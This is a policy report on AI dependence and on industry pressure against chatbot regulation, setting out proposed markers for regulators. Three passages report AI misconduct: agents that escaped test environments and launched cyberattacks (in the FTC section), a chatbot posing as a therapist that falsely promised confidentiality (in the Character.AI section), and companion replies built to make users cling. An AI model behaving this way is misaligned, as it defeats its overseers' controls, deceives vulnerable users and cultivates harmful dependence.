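Trahan's version would do even less to help companies avoid restriction. Under floor preemption, a federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the Illinois smoking law of 1989 set a maximum for most of its towns. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. A law that simply cancels stricter state rules therefore now looks unlikely, though Trump could veto a bill that leaves them in place.

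Federal pressure may have led Colorado to weaken its AI law, even without a federal law requiring it. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, so Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

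But other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### How two bills on AI companions became narrower

New York and California were the first American states to pass laws specifically about AI companions, both in 2025. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, compares earlier versions of the two bills with the final laws and concludes that both states narrowed their bills under sustained industry pressure. Companies and trade groups had argued that the bills would cover unrelated products, cost too much to follow and lead to too many lawsuits.

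The first version of New York's AI companion law defined a companion broadly, as a system that simulates a lasting human-like relationship. It mentioned features such as remembering earlier conversations, giving advice and discussing the user's wellbeing. The final law sets three requirements that are more specific, and excludes AI used for customer service, research, technical help and improving efficiency at work. It also focuses on users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

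California kept more of its plan. Users can sue, companies must report to the state, and minors get extra protection, including regular reminders to take a break. TechNet, a technology trade group, had warned that the protections for minors might force companies to check ages more strictly and so reduce users' privacy.

An early version of California's Senate Bill 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop an AI companion from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use it more. The final law omits this requirement, which was the most important loss for addressing dependence. Xin and colleagues found that neither state examined in depth how companies profit from engagement or how dependence develops. Both focused on dangers that are easier to identify and that most people already agree about.

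Some of the narrowing probably improved the laws. A bank's customer service bot may remember a customer and offer advice, but few people are likely to become emotionally attached to it. The states could also have had legal reasons to avoid regulating engagement. In March 2026 a federal appeals court kept part of another California law on hold because its limits on manipulative design were probably too vague. The industry association NetChoice brought that case, so legal doubt and industry pressure are hard to separate.

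Comparing drafts is a good way to find out what changed, but it is weak evidence that companies' requests caused the changes. Messages between legislators and lobbyists would be better evidence.

### Grants, allies and public comments

AI companies also give money to organisations that people trust. In July 2025, for example, the American Federation of Teachers, one of the largest American unions, announced a $23 million training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers have a use for this training because their students already have the technology. The grant would become political cover if the union then defended the companies against limits on AI in schools, but the grant alone does not show that this has happened.

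There is less evidence of companies mobilising their users. The people who protested against the removal of GPT-4o organised themselves, and they targeted OpenAI rather than a legislature. In 2024 TikTok used a pop-up message in its app to urge users to call Congress, and no AI provider is known to have done the same. A provider could go further and have its chatbot argue against a law in private conversations, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than a pop-up.

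Companies can also try to influence the evidence regulators see. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and a company with many experts could overwhelm an agency with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

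Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

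Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. Companies may be leaving the detailed legal work to their associations, so looking at firms alone would understate the industry's contribution.

Self-citation was common in every group and not particular to business. 38 commenters, about a third of them civil society organisations, accounted for 55% of it. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Citing unreviewed papers is normal in a fast-moving field, but it meant agencies often had to judge this work without outside reviewers' help.

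The method could have missed some industry evidence because it excluded reports that commenters attached to their submissions. It also left out mass campaigns and most short comments, so it can't show whether companies mobilised users. Counting citations also doesn't show which comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues note that industry has large advantages elsewhere, in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy may be a delaying tactic, since the companies supply so little evidence themselves. That is possible, but a firm may cite few sources because it is describing its own product.

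### What governments stand to lose

State governments acquired a stake in cigarettes through taxes and settlement payments, while their stake in AI is growing mainly through construction. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The figure covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, but it overstates the commitment to AI because it includes some unrelated items.

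Supporters of data centres promise jobs, investment and tax revenue. These benefits vary by place, because building a data centre takes far more workers than running one, and many states waive taxes on the equipment. A town that has already spent the expected revenue on a school has a stronger reason to protect its data centre than a town still negotiating for one.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would add to that stake by making it easier to build power plants and other infrastructure. In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) calls it a major boost to the AI boom. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November. The House followed on 1 December and sent it to the president, although the bill divided Democrats (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026).

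The Act also makes large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, estimates that these data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). States could use the revenue to lower other customers' bills. This is a sensible way to protect households, but it could also give them a reason to want the data centres to stay in business. Their stake is smaller than $55 billion, because a grid with fewer data centres would need fewer upgrades.

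Public pensions could also put pressure on politicians not to restrict AI. Suppose a state pension fund has $100 billion, with 40% of it in American shares, and large technology companies make up a third of those shares. If the technology shares fall by 15%, the fund loses about $2 billion, which taxpayers or public employees may eventually have to replace. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Smith. Investors may have feared stricter regulation, though share prices also fall for other reasons. A governor who saw that drop might hesitate to support a law that could cause another.

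Military use gives the federal government a more direct interest in not limiting AI, since its own forces rely on it. Rivalry with China strengthens that interest. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", and opponents of almost any restriction can argue that it would help China catch up. But the same rivalry has led to some of the strictest American rules on AI, the export controls that have limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Governments seem willing to restrict AI when they think the restriction will hurt a rival more than it hurts them.

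None of these interests requires people to depend on chatbots. They also protect some parts of the AI industry much more than others. A limit on the computing power used to train models would threaten construction jobs, share prices and perhaps military plans. An age limit or a rule against clinging replies from companion apps would threaten almost none of these. A government with a large stake in AI could therefore still restrict the products most likely to cause attachment.

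### What voters and users think

Public opinion gives politicians little reason to avoid regulation. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research centre. In the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Those votes are weaker evidence about chatbots than they might seem. Residents often object to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise, and someone who doesn't want one nearby may still use ChatGPT every day. Even strong local opposition can also have limited influence on national policy. Within a month of the vote, Congress passed its law to speed up construction.

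Some politicians want to go much further than the new state laws. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced systems. Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A bill with two sponsors is weak evidence that a restriction will pass, but it shows that members of Congress can propose a drastic one without waiting for users' approval.

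If dependence were already protecting AI, heavy users should oppose restriction more than others do. No major poll has clearly settled whether they do. Even if they did, a simple comparison would not show that dependence was the reason, because heavy users are also more likely to work in technology and to think AI is useful. A better survey would compare people who use AI equally often but differ in whether they have tried and failed to cut down. It would also need to ask about particular laws, because someone who relies on AI at work might oppose a ban on workplace assistants but support an age limit for AI companions.

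Many smokers welcomed restrictions, but AI users may be more hostile to restrictions on AI, since many get much more from it than a smoker gets from a cigarette. Their opposition would then be evidence that AI is useful, and at most partly evidence that they are dependent on it.

### Do warnings about the future distract from present harm?

Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while several heads of AI companies have warned that theirs could cause a catastrophe, which complicates the comparison with tobacco. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings serve the same purpose as the denials. In this account, talk of future disaster makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and suggests that only the companies that make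 these systems know how to control them.

Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. In May, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction from AI. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

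This sequence could reflect a strategy of distraction, but a simpler explanation also fits: executives were worried and von der Leyen took them seriously. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement between the companies is unlikely, and that they probably just noticed that the message worked. The article offers no internal documents to show even that. The case that the tobacco industry had a deliberate strategy does rest on such documents, including Fred Panzer's 1972 memo about creating doubt.

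One argument that the warnings are sincere is that many signers of the May 2023 statement had no AI company to protect. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. Warnings of catastrophe also attract regulation. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both deal with severe risks from advanced models, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have done better to call its products harmless.

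Kayser-Bril also treats the dangers as closer to science fiction than fact. The charge that warnings about them are a distraction depends heavily on that judgement, because a warning about a serious danger is useful even if it benefits the person who gives it. But even sincere warnings can draw attention away from other problems, because legislators have limited time. A committee that spends a year on catastrophic risk may never get to companion apps.

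Sceptics have some reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's leaders. Altman signed the 2023 warning, and three years later Brockman was a leading donor to the network that spent millions against a co-author of New York's law on severe AI risks. The two men may simply disagree, or Brockman may want federal rules instead of state ones. Still, a company's public concern about risk is a poor predictor of which laws its leaders will support.

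Some opposition to AI laws also comes from people with no product to sell. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that lawmakers have panicked over new technologies since the printing press, and that general laws on fraud, contracts and injury can usually handle them. It adds that rules written for one technology soon go out of date, and that large companies tend to shape them to keep out smaller rivals. A politician could use this argument as political cover for opposing a limit on chatbots, but the paper is as critical of large technology companies' influence as it is of regulators.

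The suits that Kentucky, Florida and other states have brought against Character.AI and OpenAI partly support Dickinson, since those states did not wait for Congress to pass an AI law. But general law is less suited to harm that builds up slowly. In a typical American design-defect case, the plaintiff has to show that the company could have sold a reasonable, safer version. Xin and colleagues point out that a companion without memory or a human-like personality might count as a safer version or as a different product. A plaintiff would also have to separate the chatbot's effect from earlier loneliness or illness. A specific rule, such as a ban on clinging replies to goodbyes, would avoid both problems, because a regulator could enforce it without proving what the replies had done to any one user.

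## Which markers should regulators watch?

A regulator can ban clinging replies without measuring dependence, but it still has to decide which products need such a rule and how long it can safely wait. A marker is an observable measure that would indicate growing dependence or political cover. The fourteen markers below draw on the histories of tobacco, opioids and social media and on early evidence about AI. A change in one marker is a reason to ask questions, but would rarely justify a restriction by itself.

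| Group | Marker | Precedent | Data source | Legal power to get the data | Change that should prompt inquiry | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Wanting rises as enjoyment falls | Drug craving | Repeated surveys of the same users | None needed for volunteers | The gap widens for months, and faster than in a comparison group | Random variation in answers |
| Personal | Failed attempts to cut down | Smokers who wanted to quit | Health surveys | Statistical agencies can add questions | More of the same users try and fail | A news story makes more people try |
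| Personal | Distress in outages | Replika's 2023 update | Surveys and helpline calls before and after | Federal Trade Commission orders for company records | Distress lasts more than two weeks | Upset users post more, but their mood is unchanged |
| Personal | Share of use from the heaviest tenth | Alcohol | Company usage logs | Federal Trade Commission orders | The share rises among existing users | Many casual users join |
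| Workplace | Unaided performance against a pre-adoption baseline | Colonoscopy in Poland | Tests without the tool | Licensing and accreditation rules | Scores fall in repeated tests | The later cases are harder |
| Workplace | Tested time to run without the supplier | Italy's ChatGPT block | Drills | EU finance rules, US hospital emergency rules | Work fails before a backup could start | Staff are new to the drill |
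| Workplace | Critical tasks with one supplier | The Pentagon and Claude | Contract registers | EU finance rules, procurement rules | Replacement takes longer than the task can wait | A tested backup exists outside the register |
| Provider | Retention targets that override welfare findings | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Test results and launch decisions | Federal Trade Commission orders, lawsuits | Managers launch a version despite evidence of harm | The evidence of harm was weak |
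| Provider | Research routed through lawyers | Brown & Williamson, Meta | Lists of studies, including cancelled ones | Court review of privilege claims | Studies of harm stop or become privileged | Lawyers are advising on a real case |
| Provider | Exit penalties | Cloud companies' fees for moving data | Contracts and trial exports | EU data law, consumer law | Fees exceed the cost of the transfer | The data are costly to convert |
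| Political | Preemption without a replacement standard | State smoking laws | Texts of bills | None needed | A bill cancels local rules and adds little | The local rules really conflict |
| Political | Funded user groups | National Smokers Alliance | Tax, lobbying and campaign filings | Disclosure laws, with large gaps | Providers supply most of a group's money | Members sincerely hold the same view |
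| Political | Undisclosed research ties | Center for Indoor Air Research | Company payments compared with published papers | Journal rules, subpoenas | Relevant ties are missing from papers | The tie is old or trivial |
| Political | State stake | The 1998 tobacco settlement | Budgets, pension holdings, contracts | Public-records laws | A government seeks relief for a company it regulates | The government would have done so anyway |

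Failed attempts to cut down are probably the best personal marker, because they distinguish people who cannot stop from those who don't want to. The most useful workplace marker is how long an organisation can run without its supplier, as measured in a test.

Regulators have the least power to find out about research ties. American drug companies have to report their payments to doctors, and anyone can search those payments in a federal database. No similar American law makes AI companies report what they pay academics.

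### What regulators can already collect

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they make money from engagement and how they test chatbots for harm before and after release (FTC, 2025). The answers could supply much of the evidence for the provider markers. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for a study after reports that employees might have warned their companies that the companies were doing too little to protect young users.

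The FTC is not known to have published any findings from its chatbot study by early December 2026. An FTC (2025) staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, which relied on the same power, took about a year to produce. The chatbot study focuses on children and teenagers, so it may provide little evidence about adults and none about workplaces.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation concerns risks to consumers and follows incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, so it may not deal with dependence.

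California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026, but companies do not have to send the state annual reports until July 2027. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the reports must include the number of times a company referred users to crisis services and its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. Neither measures dependence, and referrals could rise because a company got better at noticing distress.

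In September 2026 California passed a second law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported it. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*.

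How useful the law is for measuring dependence will depend on its audit provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the version that legislators considered on 1 July. That version required annual independent audits, with confidential reports to the attorney general, and would have given approved researchers access to anonymised audit data. It excluded chatbots that employers provide only to their own staff, so it would not have helped with any of the workplace markers.

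Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But the ban does not mention dependence, and no companion app is known to have paid a fine under it. Regulators have made more use of privacy law. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites Italy's €5 million fine against Replika, which was partly over age checks.

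China has the most direct rules on dependence, in force since 15 July 2026. 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) says they forbid providers to flatter users excessively or induce emotional dependence. Providers must also assess the safety of their services and register their algorithms. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) adds that providers may not make dependence a goal of the service and must be able to warn of excessive reliance. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) says that providers must remind users after two hours of continuous use and show them a pop-up when they show signs of dependency.

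Every Chinese provider of AI companions therefore needs a way to detect dependence, and regulators could ask to see the results. It is too early to know how well these methods work. The rules do not cover AI for work, education or customer service. They also encourage companies to develop companions for childcare and older people, which could give the government its own reason to keep such products available.

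The closest thing to an official list of markers for workplaces comes from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies. In October 2025 it published indicators for monitoring banks' reliance on AI suppliers. They cover how critical a service is, how few companies supply it and how easily a bank could replace it. The board cannot order banks to provide the data, and it found that most national authorities had only begun to monitor AI use.

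The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is more useful for now because it is binding. Since January 2025 it has required banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology contracts and to have tested plans for leaving suppliers of critical services. Bank regulators can therefore already look up two of the three workplace markers, which school inspectors and hospital regulators usually cannot do.

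None of these systems routinely measures failed attempts to cut down, although a survey could do so cheaply. GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a November 2026 brief from the US Congress's audit office, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That figure measures use, and asking the same people whether they had tried to stop, and what happened, would reveal more about dependence.

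The wording of such questions matters. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI". A teenager might say this after an argument with a friend, so the answer does not show whether she could do without the chatbot.

### A companion app that doubles in size

In this invented example, a companion app has a million users. A fifth of them use it for 100 minutes a day and the rest for 10, so the heaviest tenth of users account for 36% of all minutes. A phone company then includes the app with its contracts, and another million people start using it for 10 minutes a day. The heaviest tenth now account for 53% of minutes, even though none of the original users has increased their use.

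The marker for failed attempts has the opposite problem. Suppose 50,000 of the original heavy users tried and failed to cut down in the year before the phone deal, and 70,000 did so in the year after. The failure rate has risen from 25% to 35% among heavy users but fallen from 5% to 3.5% among all users, because few newcomers try and fail to cut down. A regulator could avoid both mistakes by tracking the original users separately.

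Now suppose the app fails for two days. Distressed posts surge, but a survey three weeks later finds most heavy users back to normal. This suggests that withdrawal is brief for most of them. Brief withdrawal is consistent with the evidence of compulsive use, since smokers can also find it hard to quit even though the worst of withdrawal passes within weeks.

The company's records then show that it tested two replies to users who said goodbye. One brought more people back the next day but left more of them wishing they had logged off, and managers chose that one. The company has no lobbyists or user group, and no government earns much from it, so none of the political markers has appeared. The regulator therefore has good reason to restrict such replies and would face little resistance if it did so now.

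### A hospital with one diagnostic supplier

The second invented case is a hospital that receives ten urgent brain scans an hour. It used to have ten radiologists on duty, each reading one scan an hour. It now has six, who can keep up because software from a single supplier marks likely strokes.

The radiologists score 92% on a test of old scans without the software, the same as before the hospital bought it, so by this marker they have lost no skill. But in a drill without the software, the six of them together read only six scans an hour, and the queue grows by four an hour. If the hospital can safely let 36 scans wait, it can run without the software for nine hours.

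A hospital that can manage without the software for nine hours in a drill has plenty of time if the supplier usually fixes a fault in two. But nine hours is far too little if a regulator withdraws the software for good and the hospital needs six months to hire four radiologists. A second supplier would help if the first went bankrupt, but not if a safety problem affected all software of this type.

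The personal markers are irrelevant here, because no radiologist struggles to stop using the software after work. But one political marker has changed. The health ministry has already cut four salaries from the hospital's budget, so a restriction would cost the ministry money.

If a regulator combined all fourteen markers into one score, the companion app and the hospital might both come out as moderate risks. The score would hide the fact that the app needs a change in design, while the hospital needs spare staff or a slower timetable for any restriction.

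### Testing the list on leaded petrol and CFCs

The list's basic weakness is that it comes mainly from industries that courts had found at fault or that had paid to settle lawsuits. The same markers might also be common in industries that governments restricted without much trouble.

Suppose a marker appears in 80% of industries that block restriction and in 60% of those that fail to. If one industry in five blocks restriction, seeing the marker raises the probability that an industry will do so only from 20% to 25%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a first step toward estimating them is to look at widely used products that governments did restrict.

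Leaded petrol, which stopped engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States in 1923. Several workers died making the additive the following year, and some cities and states banned its sale, but in 1926 a federal committee found no good grounds for prohibiting it. By 1970 most American petrol contained lead. Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose laboratory relied on industry money, had dominated research on its safety for decades. Several of the workplace and political markers would have been cause for alarm.

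Governments removed the lead anyway. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce other pollution. Lead ruined the converters, so carmakers wanted unleaded fuel, which larger petrol stations had to sell from 1974. Drivers of older cars could still buy leaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90% in 1985–86, and a ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

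Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, took less time to phase out. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but CFC makers and users formed an alliance in 1980 to resist further limits. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986, and countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol a year later. Rich countries had ended almost all production by 1996.

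People depended on CFCs because food and vaccines needed refrigeration. Governments dealt with this dependence by letting people keep their old refrigerators, exempting asthma inhalers for some years and creating a fund to help poorer countries switch.

A regulator using these markers would have correctly predicted that lead would be hard to remove, since 73 years passed between its first sale and the ban, but would have been wrong to conclude that dependence would prevent a ban altogether. In both cases, the markers would have left out a substitute that did the same job and the companies that stood to profit from it. A regulator should therefore also record whether a tested substitute exists and who sells it.

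This addition helps distinguish the two invented cases. The hospital wants accurate scans and would accept them from any software or radiologist, much as drivers wanted a smooth engine and didn't care about lead. Someone attached to an AI companion may not accept another one. GPT-4o's users protested its removal even though they still had ChatGPT.

Lead and CFCs are also a selected sample, chosen because governments succeeded in restricting them. Nobody appears to have run a proper test, which would list every widely used product that faced serious evidence of harm by a certain date, score each one on the markers using only what people knew at the time, and compare how long restriction took.

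### How companies could game the markers

Once a measure has legal consequences, companies have a reason to improve the number without fixing the problem. An app could avoid a rule about two hours of continuous use by pausing after an hour and 55 minutes and then restarting the count. Total daily use would be harder to manipulate, though a user with two accounts could still exceed a limit.

The provider markers could discourage honest research. A company that studies its users' wellbeing may find evidence of harm that its managers then ignore, while one that never looks will have no such evidence on file. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every large provider to run the same basic study and treating a missing study as a reason for inquiry. They could also vary the questions from year to year, although frequent changes would make trends harder to see.

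Political markers can count cooperation as a warning sign even when it leads to stricter laws. Early in 2026 the children's group Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots. Other child safety groups criticised the measure, and the partners dropped it. According to the California Assembly committee, legislators then built on the measure's framework in the bill that became Adam's Law. Someone counting links between companies and campaigners would have flagged the partnership, although it contributed to a restriction.

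### Privacy and the sale of Character.AI

Chatbot conversations may be the best evidence of attachment, but they also contain users' secrets. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". The company later offered users' conversations for sale in its bankruptcy.

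States say Character.ai's user data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The standard sale contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested, though the court could still impose some of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform, which is to keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

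Regulators rarely need chat logs, and collecting them from every provider would create an even more tempting target for thieves than one provider's logs. Surveys can measure failed attempts to stop, and a company can calculate the share of use that comes from its heaviest tenth of users without giving the regulator anyone's name. If an auditor has to check the company's figures, it can do so on the company's computers and take away only totals.

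Protecting privacy also destroys some evidence. The July version of Adam's Law would have made children's chatbots delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to longer storage. Researchers could not then look back at how an attachment had developed. That loss is probably worth accepting for children, since researchers could still ask volunteers to share their chats.

### Nobody has validated the thresholds

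The table's two-week limit for distress is a guess, and it may be too short for grief and too long for someone at risk of suicide. No study has established what share of users must fail to cut down, or how far users' skill without AI must fall, before restriction becomes much harder.

Watching many markers also makes false alarms likely. If each of the fourteen had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 77%. A sensible regulator might therefore ask a company for an explanation when one marker changes, and open a full investigation only when markers from two groups change.

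Regulators can test thresholds by publishing them and then waiting for a product to change or close. Xinhua reports recent announcements that the Chinese chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao were suspending their AI agent features. If regulators had already measured users' dependence, they could have checked whether the users with the highest scores fared worst afterwards.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise governments to be ready to replace a metric as well as adjust its threshold. Their advice concerns the most advanced AI models in general, but it applies here too. A law limiting minutes of use per day could soon be irrelevant to a personal agent that works while its owner sleeps.

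### Duties that keep restriction possible

Some of the evidence a regulator will want in 2030 will exist only if companies and employers start recording it now. They should keep the results of product tests, the measures managers used to choose between versions, and a list of studies they cancelled. Storage costs little, but a frank memo can lose a lawsuit, and employees who know this may put less in writing, as R.J. Reynolds advised its staff to do in 1984. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, who can describe what a company never wrote down. A duty to keep records should also apply to whoever buys a failed company.

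Baseline tests are equally urgent, because once staff have used AI for years, their employer can no longer measure how well they worked before it. An employer with 200 nurses could test each for two hours, which would take 400 hours of staff time. It could also introduce the AI tool in half of its wards six months before the others to separate the tool's effect from other changes, though the later wards would miss any benefit during that time.

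Exit drills take time, and switching the software off without extra staff could endanger patients. The hospital in the example could bring in four extra radiologists for a day, twice a year, to keep the queue down while its usual six worked without the software. American hospitals already have to run emergency exercises, so one of these could simulate the loss of an AI supplier.

Data portability makes it easier to restrict one provider, because users can take their records to another. EU privacy law already gives people a right to much of the data they have supplied, and fees for moving data between cloud companies are to end in January 2027. Portability also creates a security risk, since a thief who gets into an account could export years of intimate conversations at once. It does little for someone who would suffer without any AI companion, and it might help a user move an unhealthy attachment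 to a less careful company.

A provider could also plan a phased withdrawal before anyone needs it. The provider would stop new sign-ups first and give existing users notice, a way to save their conversations and a source of support. Existing harm would continue during the phase-out, so the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the harm from withdrawal by a larger amount. Many users switched to heroin after the sudden reformulation of OxyContin, so a slower change would probably have helped a lot there.

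Some campaigners want faster action. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) argues that governments should be able to recall AI companions until companies prove them safe, as they can with drugs and cars. Bernstein points out that most recalls are voluntary and that the power to order one encourages companies to test carefully. That is a good reason to give governments the power, but owners usually get a recalled car back within days, while a companion could be gone for months and return with a different personality. A recall order for a companion should therefore include a withdrawal plan unless the danger is immediate.

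Bernstein also proposes requiring approval before a product goes on sale, which would prevent users from becoming dependent on an unsafe version. American approval takes about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). AI companies replace their models much faster, so approving each one at that pace would keep every current model off the market. Regulators could instead require approval for particular features offered to children, such as long-term memory or messages that urge a user to return.

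These duties also cost the government money. In *SB 1119* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected major annual costs just for the attorney general to report on companies' audits. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of rules would be hard to follow and do little to protect children. States could reduce that burden by agreeing on one set of definitions and one reporting form, while keeping their own power to act on the results.

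Small companies could reasonably wait until they have, say, a million users before paying for audits and drills. But they should keep test records and baselines from the start, because Character.AI had millions of users within about a year of its launch, and nobody can now measure what those users were like before they started using it.
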